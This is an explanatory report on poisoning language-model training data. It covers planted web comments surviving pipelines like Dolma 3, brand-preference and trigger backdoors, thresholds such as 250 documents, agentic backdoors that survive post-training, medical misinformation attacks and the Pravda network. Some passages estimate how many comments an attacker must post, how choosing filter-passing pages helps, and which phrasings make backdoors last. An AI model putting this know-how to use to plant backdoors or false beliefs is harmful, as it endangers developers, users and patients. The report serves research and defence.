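Deduplication may not catch a comment that an attacker pastes on thousands of pages either. Besides removing duplicate pages, Ettinger and colleagues look for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. The planted comments average 37.5 words, or roughly 225 characters, so identical copies would fall below that minimum. However, the software also removes short stretches of text between longer repeated passages, so it could remove a comment that sits between two pieces of standard page text.

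### The comparison with Wikipedia

Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in the Dolma 3 pool, or 0.067%. This is a share of documents after filtering, whereas the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering, so comparing them doesn't establish that the 0.13% represents twice the reach of an attack on Wikipedia.

The comment route looks much larger when both are put on the same basis. If filtering keeps 3.8% of crawled pages, and 0.13% of crawled pages are kept with a planted comment, then about 3.5% of the kept web pages would contain one, some fifty times Wikipedia's share of documents. This figure is very artificial because it assumes that the attacker commented on every open page in more than a decade of crawls.

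A planted comment also counts for less than an article because it is shorter. It has about 50 tokens, at the usual rate of four tokens to three words, while the average document in the Wikipedia portion has about 550. Even so, protecting a few well-known sources would leave most of the web open to tampering.

### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl's archive, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of other people's sites at once. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A browser fills them by running a script after the page loads, but Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts.

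Some crawlers run page scripts, so the researchers fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held an iframe, a separate document displayed inside the page. Browsers stop the outer page from reading an iframe that comes from another site, and a crawler that collects the outer page's text misses the ad. Another 5.6% of slots contained readable text, but it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or fragments of program code, not text from advertisers.

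These results cover only advertisements that outside networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own pages. A crawler would collect such an article like any other text, but the attacker would have to get each site's publisher to accept it.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would also remove the effects of poisoning. They took 257 to 310 poisoned documents for each of four kinds of attack, split them into paragraphs, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

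| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

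Paraphrasing is meant to change the wording of a text but keep its meaning, so it destroys most backdoors that depend on an exact string but preserves most false claims. Harmful answers fall in between, because most of their content survives without the trigger that was meant to control it. Rewriting might also weaken a false claim by making thousands of copies less alike, or strengthen it by making its tone more authoritative, but the experiment measured only whether the claim was still present.

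### Brand preferences before and after post-training

Claims survive rewriting best, so Graf and colleagues used them to test how planted comments affect a model. They wrote 20 short exchanges for each of three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. Each set favoured one side, for instance by claiming that Citroën cars handle rough roads better than Renaults. They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing these exchanges, and fine-tuned the models into assistants.

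The score is how often a model prefers the favoured brand. Models trained on clean data scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points higher a model scored than a clean model of the same size when 0.001% or 0.1% of its training tokens were poisoned.

| Parameters | Before post-training, 0.001% | Before, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
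| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, the larger models were more sensitive to a small dose of poison. Little of the effect remained in them after post-training; at 1.3 billion parameters and the highest dose, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. A hundred times more poison made almost no difference to the final model at that size. With only three pairs of brands, a shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance.

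Some of this drop may come from how the researchers tested the models. They questioned each unfinished model in the same format as the poisoned text it was trained on, and each finished assistant in its own chat format. A preference that appears in one format may still be present, but weaker, in another.

The poison's effect also depended on its format. In the main experiment, the exchanges had user and assistant labels, which a moderator or filter could easily spot. Text without labels would look most natural under a blog post. At the highest dose, it still shifted the models by 17 to 20 points before post-training. After post-training, it had no measurable effect on the two largest models, with shifts of 0.1 points at 709 million parameters and −0.3 at 1.3 billion.

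Other kinds of poison can last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) taught models to run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared. They did this by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and used only clean data in post-training. The finished 0.6-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of test prompts, and the 4-billion-parameter model did so for 93%. In their experiments, post-training brought out the backdoor because it taught the models the chat format they needed to act on it.

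The difference probably arises because ordinary post-training includes many questions and answers that can change how a model compares two brands, but almost nothing about an odd trigger. Hu and colleagues also planted whole documents in dozens of styles, and it is unclear whether short comments could teach the same behaviour. The brand-preference results are therefore reassuring about crude promotion in comments, but not about backdoors.

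### How many comments would be enough

Graf and colleagues compare their estimate with a known threshold of 250 documents to argue that comments could supply enough poison. The threshold comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), in which that many documents created a backdoor in models of several sizes. Each document contained a little ordinary text, a trigger and a long run of gibberish. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000.

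A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, 250 surviving comments would be enough. If it depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need 420,000 tokens / 50 tokens per comment = 8,400 surviving comments, or about 34 times as many. The next table shows what that would take at HalfLife's rates. These are calculations, and nobody has tested either version.

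| | If document count matters | If total tokens matter |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that must survive | 250 | 8,400 |
| Comments to post (survivors / 0.0395) | about 6,300 | about 212,000 |
| Crawled pages needed to find enough open ones (survivors / 0.00134) | about 186,000 | about 6.2 million |

Even 6.2 million pages would be only 0.3% of a monthly crawl, so the web has enough comment sections in both cases. One person with a script could post 6,300 comments over a few weeks, but posting 212,000 would be a sizeable spam campaign, which would take more effort and be more likely to be discovered.

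Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents predicted an attack's success better than their share of the training data. But they did not vary document length in their main experiments, so they can't say whether a 50-token comment counts as much as a 1,680-token page. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text. They found that this damage grows with the poisoned share of tokens, roughly as a power law. A hidden behaviour could easily follow another rule, since a model can learn it without getting worse at anything else.

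The 250-document threshold also comes from a different attack, which taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The comments in the brand experiment were meant to change an opinion, so the threshold doesn't show that 250 comments would make a model prefer Citroën. The brand experiment is better evidence on that question, and it measured doses as shares of tokens. Its lowest dose, 0.001%, would be about 59 million tokens in Dolma 3 Mix, or 1.2 million surviving comments. If one comment in 25 survived, the attacker would have to post about 30 million.

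### Published pipelines help both sides

Graf and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from being able to run Ai2's filters before posting. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments containing false claims, attacks on public figures or lies about who had made a model, check whether they survived the pipeline, and revise them over several rounds. The extra rounds did not significantly improve survival. This makes sense if the surrounding page largely decides whether a comment survives, since rewording a comment doesn't help when the filters reject the page anyway.

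Choosing pages more carefully would probably help an attacker more. The attacker could first run the published filters on Common Crawl's stored copies and comment only on pages that pass. If all of those pages passed again with the comment added, only text extraction would still remove comments, and the attacker would need to post about 350 comments, instead of 6,300, for 250 to remain. This is the best case for the attacker, because a page can also be missing from the next crawl or be discarded in favour of a near-copy.

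Someone who controls a whole page and knows the filtering rules can make the page much more likely to pass. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, rebuilt a kind of page that website owners use to trap crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated nonsense. In a reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 91.9% of the pages passed when their paragraphs ended with full stops, compared with 16.4% when they didn't.

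The same openness lets outsiders audit the data. HalfLife depends on filters that anyone can run. Zhang and colleagues also searched part of the released FineWeb corpus for pages from a real crawler trap and found one. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second, which tied the text in the dataset to a particular crawler visit. In DCLM-Pool, the unfiltered collection behind DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues kept one file for each of Common Crawl's raw files, so when Common Crawl deletes something from its archive, the maintainers can delete the same material from the corresponding file. If a pipeline were secret, an attacker would have to guess at the filters, but no outsider could trace a planted page.

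### Limits of the estimate

HalfLife's third factor, 5.5%, comes from a single pipeline, and other developers filter very differently. Zhang and colleagues ran a sample of raw Common Crawl pages through reproductions of the pipelines for FineWeb, C4 (an older web corpus) and DCLM-Baseline, which kept 8.7%, 15.3% and 0.2% of the pages respectively. Replacing the 5.5% with these rates would give overall estimates of about 0.21%, 0.37% and 0.005%. These estimates are rough because the sample included every kind of page and the pipelines extract text with different software, which may treat comments differently. But they suggest that the 0.13% could be several times too low or more than twenty times too high for another developer.

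Graf and colleagues also use Common Crawl as a proxy for the crawlers that large AI companies run, which may visit other pages, return at other intervals and handle scripts differently. The 3.4% figure may also be too high, because they detected comments from the page's code, which doesn't show whether the site's server blocks automated posts or whether a moderator deletes them soon afterwards. A test on live sites would answer this, but it would require tampering with strangers' sites in the way the study warns about.

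The estimate could be too low for languages with less text on the web. An attacker needs fewer planted comments to reach a given share of the training data in those languages, so Graf and colleagues expect developers who build models for them to be more exposed.

### Separating comments from pages

The most direct defence is for the extraction software to recognise comments, so that developers could drop them or hold them to stricter standards than the article above them. Dropping all comments would be simple and would prevent tampering through them wherever the software identifies them correctly. However, it would also discard useful discussion, and it is hard to apply to a forum, where users' posts are the content.

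Graf and colleagues also suggest filtering by provenance, which would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This keeps the text in the dataset but penalises many legitimate small sites whose default settings allow such posts. It would work better if datasets recorded which parts of a page came from visitors.

Their third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag comments added since the previous crawl. Most new comments are legitimate, so a developer would need further evidence of tampering, such as similar claims appearing on hundreds of unrelated sites in the same month. Dolma 3 works against this defence because it keeps the latest of the near-identical copies of a page, which is the most likely to include a newly planted comment.

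Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and using moderation tools that catch repetitive comments. Of the pages in the platform count that accept comments without an account, 79% use WordPress, so changing its default settings could do more than persuading site owners one at a time. Owners already have a reason to block spam, but few have a stake in what a language model learns from their pages.

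## How much poisoned text changes a language model

The threshold of 250 documents comes from an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in October 2025. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Earlier researchers had usually described an attack by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled, and the experiment tested whether that is the right measure.

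A year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues had planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same quantity of poison, and the results couldn't show whether the percentage or the count matters. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have to write more poison as models grow if the percentage matters, but not if the count does.

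### A trigger followed by gibberish

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from The Pile, a large open corpus, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes nonsense after the trigger.

This backdoor lets an attacker make a product fail on cue, but little else. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to study because a freshly pretrained model will continue harmful text even without the trigger. Researchers can't tell whether the trigger works until post-training has taught the model to refuse.

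The researchers measured the nonsense by its perplexity, a score for how improbable a text looks to a language model. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *n* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text has noticeably broken down.

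The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, in line with the usual scaling rule. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They used three doses of poison and three random seeds for each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

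The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The table shows the share of the training data that 250 documents of average length (250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens) make up at each size. The last column gives the calculated number of such documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the same data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
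|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Larger training sets help an attacker who needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, because a corpus drawn from more web pages offers more places to plant the same 250. Larger sets would protect developers if the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, since a person who can place 250 documents on the web probably can't place 155,000.

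How far this result extends is unknown, because the experiment did not test larger datasets or models. Its largest run used less than a twentieth as many tokens as Dolma 3 Mix contains, and leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The result held over a twentyfold range of data, so it may well hold over the next twentyfold increase.

### Why 250 worked and 100 did not

Souly and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. Developers train models on batches of text, and the software adjusts the model's weights a little after each batch. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a long run, most of them land in different batches, so the model gets roughly 250 small updates toward the backdoor. A hundred were apparently too few, so the threshold for this behaviour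 lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

The timing of the backdoor fits this account. Models of different sizes began to respond to the trigger after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then. The trigger also hardly ever appears in ordinary web text, so more clean text does little to teach the model that something else should follow it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any remaining dilution.

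The researchers then tested a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. Pythia's developers had published intermediate versions of the model, so the researchers could resume training from the halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

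Another test resumed Pythia's training from three points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, using only poisoned examples. The backdoor took hold after about four batches in each case, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no effect. But four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, some sixteen times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. Packing poison into the same batch wastes much of it, as expected if the number of separate updates containing poison matters. This test also used a different behaviour, so the figure of 250 applies to poisoned documents scattered through the training data and to one very simple backdoor.

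### Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 100,000 examples

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the German backdoor in that model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

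They also fitted a formula to those results. With *n* examples in total, of which *β* are poisoned, the success rate is roughly

(2 / *n*)^*k*, where *k* = 0.9^*β*.

Solving this for *β* at 80% success gives a requirement only about one-sixth higher at *n* = 100,000 than at *n* = 1,000, so the amount of clean data has only a very weak effect. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one describes only these runs.

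The developer's settings had a much larger effect. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90 out of 1,000. An outside attacker doesn't know the learning rate and would have to allow for that.

### Results that don't fit a simple count

Other fine-tuning experiments contradict the rule. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemma 3 in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, a share of 40% in both sets. The paper concludes that the percentage determines success, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues concluded, although both counts may have been past the point where more poison helps. A share of 40% is plausible for a small fine-tuning set that an attacker has supplied, but nobody could reach it in a web crawl.

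Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists in response to requests containing the name Michael, under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that a copy without the instruction had written for requests that did not mention Michael, the trained model answered in German to 72% of test prompts containing Michael and to none containing other names.

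Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

The researchers explain this with a small regression model. Suppose the model has to decide how much of the German trait belongs to the task of continuing a number list and how much to the name. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so training determines only the sum of the weights:

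*w*(task) + *w*(name) = 1.

Training then tends to attribute the German to the task. A test question about something else contains the name but not the task, so the model produces no German. Clean lists contain the task without the name or the German, which forces *w*(task) toward 0 and *w*(name) toward 1. Unrelated clean data lacks this contrast, and the effect weakened in a test with unrelated instruction data.

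This may also explain why Souly and colleagues found so little effect from extra clean data. For every poisoned example in their Llama experiments, they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Every run therefore already showed the contrast between requests with and without the trigger, so extra clean data added little. If so, the two results disagree less than they seem to. In pretraining, ordinary text without the trigger presumably provides plenty of contrast, but Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

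The same number of poisoned examples can also work well or badly depending on which ones the attacker picks. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied which examples from a common pool they poisoned, while keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Across three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

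Examples affect one another, so choosing those that score best individually doesn't find the strongest set. Muhamed and colleagues write the strength of a set as a sum of individual effects plus a term for every pair. The term is negative if the two examples largely duplicate each other and positive if they have more effect together than separately. With 900 candidates, there are about 10²¹ possible sets of nine, too many to test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a few hundred models, trained a small language model to predict which sets would do well, and tested only the most promising ones. On average, this raised the success rate by 30 percentage points over the best method that scores examples separately.

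An attacker who posts text for a future web crawl can't run that search on the developer's model, though in these experiments a predictor trained on small fine-tuning runs also worked for full-sized ones. The result matters more for defenders, because a laboratory that tests its model with randomly chosen poison may measure a 20% success rate and report a modest risk, when a careful attacker with the same number of examples could do far better. Any threshold, including the figure of 250 documents, also applies only to a particular way of writing the documents.

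### General damage follows the percentage

A poisoner who only wants to make a model worse faces yet another rule, the power law that Halder and colleagues found. It relates the corrupted share *ε* of the pretraining tokens to the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

*Δ*(*ε*) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*.

A simple argument gives *a* = 2. Training ends near a minimum of the error, where a small shift in the weights raises the error in proportion to the square of the shift. The shift is proportional to *ε*, so halving the poison would quarter the damage. In the training runs, *a* was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues argue that this happens because models learn much of what they know from rare examples, so this smooth approximation fails.

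A larger clean corpus does dilute this kind of attack. But the experiments used more poisoned text than someone planting a backdoor would. The damage also shows up in any ordinary measurement of quality, so the attack is of little use to someone who wants to stay hidden.

### What later training removes

A backdoor that a model learns in pretraining has to last through the rest of pretraining and then through post-training. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor worked less often as Pythia continued training on clean text. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so much of it came early and each further drop took several times more training. But clean training also helped the attacker by making a tester less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes also reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger, and clean training quickly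 corrected this.

Fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect. When all the poison came at the start, continued fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack's success to nearly zero. The researchers also imitated safety training for the German backdoor by training the models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced success to below 30%, and for Pythia, longer training on them reduced it almost to zero. This was an easy test for the defence, because the examples contradicted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

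Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, in which poisoned pretraining data leads to a finished assistant that still misbehaves after realistic post-training. They call the earlier evidence inconclusive. Yiming Zhang and colleagues had found that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning and further training on people's preferences between answers, but backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Their models had up to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models retain backdoors better, but they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than during pretraining.

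Hu and colleagues planted a file-path backdoor during pretraining, and it lasted through three stages of clean post-training that turned the models into agents able to run commands on a user's computer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. These rates count any success in 32 attempts, which favours the attacker but suits an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly.

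The effect depended heavily on how the poisoned text presented the rule. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, while others stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a routine repair. The statements produced the 92.7%, while the imitated conversations reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned way of replying but don't correct a false claim the model has learned about how a system works.

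The choice of trigger also mattered. The high figures are for a trigger that is a kind of file path and could appear in a user's own request. The same model reached 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to slip into something the agent reads.

These results also make the 250-document threshold look less general. Hu and colleagues lowered the dose of the rare-string attack in single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The document counts for the two higher doses in the table are calculated from the count for the lowest dose.

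| Share of tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts on which the finished agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The smallest dose was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, and was spread over ten times as many documents. After post-training, the backdoor worked on one prompt in seventy. That rate is still dangerous if the command lets an intruder in, but an attacker couldn't rely on it. The middle dose worked less often than the smallest, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance because they ran each dose only once. The corpus stayed the same size throughout, so the amount of poisoned text and its percentage of the corpus fell together, and we can't tell from this experiment which of them matters for a backdoor of this kind.

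The effect of model size is also unsettled. This backdoor was stronger in larger models, but the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded most in their larger models. Larger models are probably better both at keeping what later training leaves alone and at relearning what it corrects, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

### False claims about vaccines

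An attacker can make a language model give bad medical advice without a trigger. Daniel Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, which Nature Medicine published in January 2025. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told his hospital system, NYU Langone in New York, that language models rely heavily on unverified training data.

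The team poisoned The Pile, the corpus from which Souly and colleagues took the openings of their documents. The Pile combines biomedical literature from the PubMed database with text from the open web. Reviewed papers in a corpus don't protect a model from false claims elsewhere in it, since the model learns to predict both during pretraining.

According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

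How serious this is depends on whether the 4.8% is a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 10 questions in 100, a relative rise would bring that to about 10.5, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to nearly 15. Either way, the effect is small compared with the gibberish backdoor, even though the model was trained on more than twice as many poisoned tokens.

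An invented trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to teach a model how to respond to it. False articles about vaccines, by contrast, have to outweigh all the accurate text on a common subject. The success of an attack that plants a false belief therefore probably depends more on the poisoned share of the text about that subject than on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the whole corpus. If so, a rare disease with only a few hundred pages about it would be an easier target than vaccines.

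AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, describes the attack as simulated. The study is evidence that patients could be harmed, but it doesn't document any actual harm to patients.

Ordinary tests are poor at catching such a model. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) calls this the most worrying part of the study. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of the clinical use of language models, also cites poisoning research in which corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. A medical benchmark covers a whole field, so a change in the answers about one subject barely changes the total score. Many benchmarks also ask for the best of several listed answers, which a model may pick correctly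 even if it would say something false in conversation.

*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* describes a more direct check, which compares each answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags any it can't find in the graph. The check doesn't depend on the training data or on knowing what the attacker wrote. But it may flag a correct new finding that isn't in the graph yet, and it can miss an answer that misleads only through emphasis or omission.

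### Finding a falsehood and finding a backdoor

A poisoned medical model gives the same false answer to any patient, doctor or tester who asks the right question, so some of them will eventually notice. A tester's main difficulty is choosing which of the countless possible claims to check. Showing that somebody planted the error is harder than finding it, because models also make mistakes without being poisoned, and the web contained vaccine misinformation long before the experiment. An investigator would have to trace the claim to documents in the training data and then find out who put them there.

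A backdoor can go undetected no matter how many ordinary questions a model is asked. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On requests without the trigger, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and never on a standard set of command-line tasks. A developer would therefore learn little about whether a model like this had a backdoor from benchmark scores or user complaints.

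Poisoning may be easier to detect in the training data. A few hundred documents with the same strange string just before gibberish would be easy to find for anyone who looked, and a quality filter might already have removed them. Fluent statements about an ordinary file path would be much harder to find by searching. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, because so few are needed to affect a model.

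Testing a suspicious dataset by itself can miss a backdoor. A developer might fine-tune a spare model on a purchased dataset, see nothing wrong, and mix the dataset with the company's own data. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the dataset would have passed this test, and the backdoor would have appeared only after the mixing. Testing a model trained on the final mixture is safer, but the tester still has to include the trigger in a prompt to find the backdoor.

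For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the model can do. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, check each command before it runs and ask a person to approve the risky ones. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the attack does nothing until the agent executes a command. These controls don't help with a medical falsehood, because the answer itself is harmful.

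These defenses also work against prompt injection, which *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes as often a more pressing risk than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. An attacker who can put an instruction in a web page or clinical note that the tool will read doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a new model.

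## Propaganda and protest material published for crawlers

Researchers ran the poisoning experiments described so far on their own computers. The best-documented suspected attempt to influence language models through the public web is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Some artists and other opponents of AI companies have also published altered images and text, hoping crawlers will collect them.

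### The Pravda network

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Software copies articles from Russian state media and posts from Telegram channels, translates them, and distributes them among sites aimed at particular countries, languages or politicians. The sites do no reporting of their own. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the US non-profit American Sunlight Project, lists 97 such sites.

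The report also contains the most widely repeated figure about the network, an output of more than 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, found an average of 213.4 per site, and scaled that up to the whole network and a full year. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site published more than half of the sample's 2,134 articles, and without it the same calculation would give about 2 million a year. But the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

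Later accounts presented the estimate as a count of articles published in 2024, although the researchers took their sample in January and February 2025. The order of magnitude seems right, because a dashboard run by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst has recorded more than 3.7 million articles in total. Output on some sites may have fallen since then. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found over 800,000 articles on the German site in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

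Hardly anyone reads these sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the linked Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the operators were probably writing for software. It called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of text so that language models will repeat it. It also suggested that the operators may want to saturate the web with pro-Russian material and make claims more believable by repeating them in many places. The bad design and tiny audience would also fit an operator who only needs to show a client a large output.

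John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, has stated the aim openly. He told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The network has spread claims that Dougan promoted, but NewsGuard does not describe him as its operator.

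Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions, describe a similar plan. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, the firm proposed about 200,000 web pages for Germany and monthly edits to "train" six AI platforms. iPress' *Bloomberg* reports that Bloomberg confirmed 42 of the firm's sites exist. The documents are good evidence of a different organisation's intent, but they don't show that any model changed.

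### How often chatbots repeated the claims

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Its analysts asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest.

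Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never been available in Ukraine, so the country's president had not banned it. When the analysts asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban. One chatbot cited three articles from a Pravda site.

The 33% figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. A third of the requests came from someone posing as a propagandist, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning. The figure also doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence, since its sites copy claims from elsewhere. A chatbot could have found the same claim on the site of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Only 56 responses, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, and some of those responses refuted the claim.

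Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used the Pravda link as support for the claim.

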